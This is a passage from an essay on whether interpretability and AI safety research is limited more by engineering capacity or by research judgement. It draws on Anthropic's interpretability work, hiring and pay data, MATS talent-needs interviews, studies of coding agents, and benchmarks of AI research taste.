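In "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem. He now thought there had been very significant progress on it, but saw five more hurdles ahead, followed by the work of understanding the network. In a companion note he compared very rare features to dark matter. Claude has information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the dictionary had features only for some of the city's neighbourhoods. He guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, and that some might be impossible to find.

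Olah was optimistic about the hurdles, partly because people could work on them at the same time, whereas superposition had blocked work on other problems. If he was right, the team could make good use of more staff, but it would need people to devise methods as well as people to scale them up.

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper before it came out, and in *EIS XIII* he judged that the paper fell short of them. He praised the experiments but thought the paper did too little to show that sparse autoencoders were useful for practical safety work. He also worried that research of this kind could amount to "safety washing", making a company look safer than it is. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues had compared steering the model with their features to steering it with directions calculated from a handful of examples, and the features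 usually worked better. But they said they hadn't rigorously compared their features with other steering methods.

A reader replied to Casper that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests, "but they can't run the scaling experiment". This is a fair defence of Anthropic's priorities, since only its staff could study Claude's activations. But the reader also accepted that the tests still needed doing. Many of them would have required good experimental design more than a cluster of chips.

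People outside Anthropic have since done work at this scale on models with public weights. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how its engineers collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. They adapted software built to generate text quickly, adding the ability to save activations and steer the model. Goodfire presented this as hard engineering, so Anthropic isn't alone in needing engineers for work at this scale.

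### The method in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's next large project changed both the method and the scale. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several layers of a model at once. It addresses what Templeton and colleagues had called a fundamental problem, that a model may spread one feature over several layers. Yet a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's announcement, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, saw few new concepts in the work and called it mostly "a triumph of engineering schlep, massive compute and painstaking manual analysis".

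By then researchers disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders were worth the effort. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that Google DeepMind was judging them by their immediate usefulness, while Anthropic saw them as a step towards a much more complete understanding of models.

Nanda, who by then led interpretability research at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a detector that researchers train on labelled examples to recognise one thing in a model's activations, such as a harmful request. He called probes really simple and really boring, and said they work. He wanted a portfolio of methods that would each add some confidence that a system was safe.

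Probes need far less engineering than dictionaries. At the illustrative width of 4,096, a basic probe has 4,096 weights and a constant, compared with 279 billion weights for the large dictionary. Researchers still need a tool like Garcon to access the activations. They also have to know in advance what they are looking for, whereas a dictionary may reveal a concept that nobody thought to check. A team's need for engineers therefore depends partly on which method it trusts.

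Anthropic's team also uses its methods in safety audits, which are closer to the kind of test Casper wanted. But using a method in an audit doesn't show that it finds more problems than a probe would. On its research page, Anthropic now describes "an evolving approach" and highlights natural language autoencoders, for which it trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Even without a dictionary of features, a method like this needs software that can extract activations from a very large model.

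Scientific questions also remain. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Nanda, and Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, that understanding AI models resembles biology more than engineering, because nobody deliberately designed the mechanisms inside them. Josh Batson made a similar point about his own team at Anthropic in *Interpretability*, a talk to mathematicians on 31 August 2026 (Batson, 2026). He said the team had found many striking phenomena inside models and traced some of them to particular vectors and matrices, but had no strong theory of how the data, the model and the training process produce them. He brought the mathematicians a list of open problems.

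## Are engineers scarcer than good research judgement, and do coding agents change that?

### What adverts, pay and applications can show

Companies write job adverts to attract applicants, so they tend to present the open job as the most important one. In its 2024 advert for an interpretability research engineer, Anthropic wrote that few things could speed up the team's progress more than "great infrastructure". Anthropic's *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an advert from the same year, has nearly the same sentence about "great managers". The sentence about managers still appeared in January 2026 in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, alongside a note that the team had no manager jobs open. A team can be short of both, but nearly identical wording in adverts for different jobs is weak evidence about which one is the bottleneck.

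Pay is better evidence because it costs the company money. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised $315,000 to $560,000 a year for an interpretability research engineer and the same range for a research scientist on the same team. If engineers were much harder to hire, we might expect Anthropic to offer them more. But the range is wide enough to hide a large difference in actual pay, and it excludes shares in the company. Anthropic also has a reason to pay both groups alike if it wants them to do each other's work. Salaries also depend on what rival employers offer, not just on how much one more person would speed up the research. The advertised range for managers stopped at $425,000, despite what Anthropic had written about their value.

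In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume described hiring performance engineers, the chip specialists whom Sholto Douglas considered scarce. In November 2023 Anthropic was spending much more on chips than before and didn't have enough of these engineers. Hume asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the team could interview. He then designed a take-home test. More than 1,000 people have completed it, and "dozens" of them now work at Anthropic. So many people wanted the job, but few met the standard, and Anthropic also lacked the staff time to find them.

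Readers of Andy Jones's 2021 essay described the same high bar from a job seeker's perspective. One had just been rejected for a research job at Anthropic and decided to treat the essay as the explanation. The rejection is consistent with Jones's claim that engineers were the greater need. An experienced engineer with a child to raise could only work part-time from home, but Anthropic required people to come to the office. A self-taught programmer complained that people in AI safety called the situation an emergency but had room only for exceptional programmers who lived in the right place. An employee of Cohere, another AI company, supported Jones, saying that the same kind of technical talent was a major bottleneck for its safety team.

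Around that time, Redwood Research had 500 applicants for a machine-learning training course. It increased the number of places from 20 to 30 and still turned away many people who seemed "very promising and competent" for lack of room. So part of the shortage was in training places, and good engineers who couldn't get one would not have been counted as qualified candidates.

### Does the choice of research create the shortage?

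Vacancies reflect the needs of existing projects, whether or not those are the right projects. Anthropic needs engineers partly because it has bet on large experiments. If the most important safety problems need new theory, or a research programme that nobody has started, the field could be severely short of people who can set a direction even while every employer in it advertises for engineers.

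The best evidence on what employers across the field want comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Carson Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They divided the people the field needs into three types. "Connectors" link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. "Amplifiers" manage people and projects.

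Interviewees at large AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI most wanted experienced Iterators. Their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nearly every job at these companies required excellent software skills, because many developers would struggle with such large codebases. These findings support the claim that such teams have more ideas than they can test. But the interviewees wanted someone closer to a scientist who programs, like Trenton Bricken, than to an infrastructure specialist.

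Organisations with fewer than ten staff also ranked Iterators first, with machine-learning engineers second, and those with ten to 30 staff mostly wanted Amplifiers. These rankings don't support the claim that engineers are the greatest shortage across the whole field.

Few organisations wanted another Connector. Asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" guy, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, since many people who offered ideas didn't have good ones. This suggests that good ideas were scarce.

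Employers may also undervalue Connectors. According to yams and colleagues, most small organisations exist because one Connector wanted a team to pursue a particular vision, and such a founder has little need for someone with a different one. Thirty such organisations could all report a shortage of Iterators even if the field most needed a new idea better than any of theirs.

Some critics of Anthropic make a more serious version of this objection. They expect methods that work on today's models to fail on systems far more capable than people. They argue that to avoid this, researchers may need to reason very precisely about abstract questions that philosophers have never settled. They think this could take a few people decades, however many engineers help. They also worry that Anthropic's culture favours questions that experiments can answer. If they are right, better infrastructure mostly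 speeds up research on the easier part of the problem.

People usually reply that untested ideas are easy to come up with, and that even good researchers often can't tell which ones will work until they try them. Experiments also train judgement. In the MATS study, Iterators improved their research taste by running many experiments and discussing them with others in the field. If an engineer cuts the time for an experiment from a week to a day, a researcher can learn from seven results in the time it used to take to get one.

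This is a good reply when an experiment gives a clear answer, but it is less persuasive for a choice between whole research programmes, where it may take years to find out who was right. Yams and colleagues wrote that many Connectors have theories about the dangers of advanced AI that evidence can't yet correct. Engineers can't speed up the testing of such theories until someone knows how to design the experiments.

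By the end of 2025, supervision had become a major bottleneck for technical organisations. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, and heard that there were too few senior people to supervise the many talented juniors entering the field. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so organisations hired people who needed almost no supervision. MATS described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments.

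MATS also found that the leading AI companies now treated safety research and putting safety methods into products as distinct jobs. The product jobs needed senior software engineers, and companies often filled them with existing staff. In 2021, Jones said that the line between research and engineering was dissolving at every industrial lab he knew.

Both MATS reports summarise impressions from interviews and don't measure how much research another engineer or senior researcher would add. MATS also raises money to train researchers, so it benefits if people believe researchers are scarce. Still, it didn't only recommend the kind of people it trains. Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the 2024 study, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way to help the field grow was to find more Amplifiers. His view is a reason to take Anthropic's sentence about great managers seriously.

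### What coding agents do to the shortage of engineers

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little human help. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) studied how its own staff used one. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, dating from February and August that year.

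On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They also estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The pre-training team used Claude Code mainly to build new features, and much of this consisted of running extra experiments, so the team could test some ideas that it had previously lacked the engineers to try.

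More than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Staff generally kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste" for themselves, but this was changing. Designing and planning code rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February to 10% in August.

Anthropic warned that the productivity figures were hard to verify. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer. METR, a non-profit that studies AI, had found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI helped them. When Anthropic adopted Claude Code, the number of changes per engineer per day to its code rose 67%, but that count doesn't measure whether the changes led to better research.

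If the 50% figure is right and applies to the whole job of testing an idea, the team with 40 ideas and room for ten tests a quarter could now run 15, given enough computing power. That would leave 25 ideas waiting, so its capacity to run experiments would still be the bottleneck.

Research taste would be worth more too. If eight of the 40 ideas are useful, 15 tests chosen at random find three of them on average, while a researcher who picks twice as well finds six. That is an advantage of three useful results, up from two when the team could run only ten tests. The advantage peaks at four with 20 tests, then shrinks to zero when the team can test all 40 ideas. The team then needs better ideas, because faster engineering and better selection from the old list no longer help.

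Hume's hiring test shows how quickly agents improved at one difficult kind of engineering. Candidates had four hours to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone, so Hume rewrote the test to begin where Opus 4 got stuck and cut the time to two hours.

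Claude Opus 4.5 passed the new version in under an hour, then stopped at what looked like a hard limit, as most people did. It found the trick for getting past that limit only after Hume, who knew a better answer existed, told it how fast the program could run. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human score. People given unlimited time could still beat the model by a wide margin. Hume's third version uses strange programming puzzles because Claude has seen fewer problems of that kind, but they look much less like the job.

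Even so, Hume wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic still needed "more strong engineers". The performance engineers had plenty to do, but their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they were correct, and simplifying the code Claude wrote. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so some of that work may have shifted again.

More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

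| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Goodfire adapted software of this kind to study a very large model. If OpenAI's figures apply elsewhere, agents would help an interpretability team least with some of its hardest infrastructure.

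The Rundown AI, a newsletter, pointed out limitations in an earlier OpenAI report, from September. People had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and the success rates left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents. Agents also use a lot of computing power themselves. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. A lab that replaces scarce engineers with agents may end up short of computing power instead, as Sholto Douglas described at Google.

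Agents may also reduce a researcher's need for an engineer's help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People usually decided what to do and left Claude to decide how. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. People who knew more about a task's subject succeeded more often and got more work out of each instruction. A researcher who understands neural networks but is only a fair programmer would therefore benefit from coding agents. However, people chose their own tasks, and software engineers may have chosen harder ones.

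MATS heard that coding agents made experienced engineers more valuable. Senior engineers noticed and corrected an agent's bad designs, while juniors often accepted them and produced tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite. A company might therefore want fewer junior engineers and still be unable to find enough senior ones.

More code also strains the infrastructure that handles it. Anthropic reported on its engineering blog that the number of changes its staff merged each day had grown more than tenfold, and that source control, the system for tracking and combining those changes, had become its "biggest development bottleneck". The company moved to a system of its own within five months. The bottleneck affected software development across the company, and Anthropic didn't say how much it delayed interpretability research, but it was still advertising for interpretability infrastructure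 engineers in August 2026.

### Can AI supply the judgement too?

AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments as well as writing code. If agents only wrote code, research taste would become steadily more important until teams could test everything. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments separately from programming. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them. The study compared 20 models with 24 human experts, using the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

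The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing power to reach the same score. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run. With only eight tasks, the efficiency estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

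This is strong evidence against the idea that research taste will remain a purely human skill. But Jaffe and Sherburn defined research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and they didn't test how well models choose problems because they gave every model a fixed one. The tasks also represented AI research and development in general, where a score can show whether an experiment helped, while safety researchers often have no such score.

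*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested a task closer to choosing a problem. Models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and their answers were compared with the preferences of experienced safety researchers. The paper estimated that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance. The test used 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, so more computing power may close part of the gap with researchers.

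Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only strong preferences and pairs with a clear difference in score. Some of the early disagreement came from misread proposals, but some was about whether a technique would work. If experienced researchers disagree this much, an employer that is short of research taste will have trouble recognising it in an applicant.

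A test in political science also suggests that models design studies better than they choose questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading scholar in the field. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different split in *IdeaTaste*, with models matching researchers on broad directions but falling far behind on specific approaches. They gave six models the research literature as of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. However, this method rewards a model for predicting what other people will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had thought of would get a low score.
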